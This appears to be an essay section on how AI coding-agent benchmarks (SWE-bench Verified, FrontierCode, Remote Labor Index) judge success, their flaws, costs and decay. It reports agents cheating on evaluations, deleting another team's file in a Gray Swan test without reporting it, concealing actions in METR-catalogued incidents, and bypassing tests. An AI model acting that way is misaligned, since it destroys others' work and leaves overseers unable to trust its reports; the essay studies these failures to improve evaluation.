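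NIST, the US standards agency, used software to search older evaluation records for cheating, and people confirmed each case it found. NIST warns that the software may have missed some cases. One type of cheating is solving a task with information the agent wouldn't have in the real situation, and NIST uses SWE-bench Verified as an example. Hiding the tests doesn't prevent this if an agent can find the answer elsewhere.

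### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to measure whether a project would accept an agent's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The maintainers of those projects wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

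Several parts of the method address the faults in SWE-bench. If an agent's function names differ from those in the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to them, which should prevent failures like the one with `get_annotation`. Each task's author must also write a valid solution that differs from the reference, and loosen the criteria if that solution fails. To find criteria that are too lenient, the author tries to pass them with deliberately bad work. Agents' own tests must fail on the old code, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed doesn't detect it.

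One successful alternative shows that the criteria aren't tied to a single solution, but not that every good solution would pass. In one task, the agent had to create a `LOG_WARNING` function and use it for every warning the program prints. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line through the new function and the rest directly. The program's output is the same either way, but the solution fails a blocker and scores zero. Lu and colleagues object that if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` prints, the lines of a message could end up in different places.

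The maintainer's objection is sensible, and a test of the program's current output couldn't have revealed the problem. But another maintainer might have merged the change and tidied it up afterwards. This maintainer's view is the right standard for predicting whether this project would accept the work. If the benchmark is meant to measure coding ability in general, though, the zero partly reflects one person's decision about what should block a merge. Averaging over many projects reduces the effect of individual tastes, but not of tastes that most maintainers share.

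Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from 55% more projects. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers had found subtle errors in those changes. One automated audit found a security hole in an accepted change that SWE-bench would have treated as correct.

The new version also has 43% more blockers, which can make it better at catching faults but more likely to reject good work. If each blocker wrongly rejected 2% of good solutions, independently of the others, 18% of good solutions would score zero with ten blockers and 25% with 14.

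Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. If the instruction describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both. This resembles the SymPy problem, where passing the tests required fixes that the description didn't mention. Cognition justifies these requirements by arguing that an agent can infer them from the instructions and the existing code. Whether a requirement is fair therefore depends on what a competent programmer would infer, and people can disagree about that too.

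| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

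These are Cognition's results from October 2026, with each model at its best setting for reasoning effort. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.0.

Cognition also developed SWE-2, one of the models in the table, so it is scoring its own product. The published figures show no obvious sign that this favours SWE-2. According to *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026), the company made the model by further training Kimi K3. SWE-2 scores higher than Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, and its lead is similar on three other coding benchmarks, at 4.5 to 5.8 points. If Cognition had trained SWE-2 to suit its own graders, one would expect a larger gain on FrontierCode than elsewhere.

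### At least as good as a professional's work

The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

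The professional's work is still a reference, but it sets a level of quality instead of a pattern to copy. An agent asked for a logo can succeed with a completely different one. However, the result depends on who did the original job. A careless professional sets a standard that is easy to meet, while the agent can fail against an outstanding one even if most clients would happily accept its work.

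A human professional wouldn't score 100% on such a measure either. If two professionals are equally good and judges rate a share t of their pairs of work as ties, each does at least as well as the other in (1 + t)/2 of the comparisons. That is 50% if judges never call a tie and 70% if they call one 40% of the time. A score of 41.3% may therefore be closer to professional level than it looks, but how close depends on how often judges call ties.

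| | SWE-bench Verified | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for success | Passes hidden tests | Clears every blocker | Judges rate it at least as good as a professional's work |
| How one person's choices affect the score | The tests may require details of one programmer's solution | A maintainer decides what counts as a blocker | One professional's work sets the level |
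| Can a different approach succeed? | Only if it fits the tests | Usually, if it follows the project's conventions | Yes, if the judges like the result |
| Recent high score | 80.9% (February 2026) | 49.1% (November 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The last two columns can't be compared directly, because FrontierCode gives partial credit to solutions that clear the blockers. The benchmarks also test different work. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than four points on FrontierCode 2.0 but scores almost twice as high on the Remote Labor Index.

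### Damage on the way to the goal

A final-state check covers only what its author thought to inspect. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

Such behaviour also occurs outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and tried to conceal what it had done. An evaluator who looks only at the finished work could easily miss what the agent concealed.

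*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints from users. A language model sorted them, placing 622 under destructive actions and 217 under reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a test that an agent has quietly bypassed, so the counts are weak evidence of which problem is more common. The complaints still show why an evaluator should check for damage as well as success.

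One remedy is to compare everything before and after the task. SWE-bench's second set of tests does this for a program's existing functions, and FrontierCode can limit which files an agent changes and by how much. The evaluator then has to decide which changes are acceptable. For example, an agent told to free disk space has to delete something, and the check has to identify which files other people still need. A recording of what an experienced administrator left alone could help here, since people often follow unwritten rules.

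Some harm appears only after the evaluation ends. The fault in the `LOG_WARNING` solution would have no effect until someone changed the function, perhaps years later. To penalise it now, the evaluator has to rely on a maintainer's prediction of what will cause trouble.

### Building and maintaining the checks

Outcome checks take far more expert work than recording a demonstration. The original review for SWE-bench Verified required about 5,100 assessments, and the later audit required at least another 828. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, or over 6,000 hours for the first 150 tasks.

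Tests at least take little work to reuse. Lu and colleagues ran every model five times on each task, producing 750 solutions per model at each level of reasoning effort. If a maintainer took 20 minutes to review each one, that would take 250 hours. Written criteria, tests and a judge model avoid this manual review, but the judge model may apply a criterion differently from the maintainer who wrote it. In OpenAI's GDPval, by contrast, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the solutions, an approach OpenAI calls resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

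The checks also become less useful over time. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it, and Cognition replaced the first FrontierCode in less than five months. Changes in the software environment can make a sound test fail. Epoch AI uses only the 484 of the 500 problems that it could validate on its own systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Keeping tasks private slows memorisation but makes the checks harder to audit. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark was public, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". Cognition doesn't plan to publish its FrontierCode tasks, and Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".
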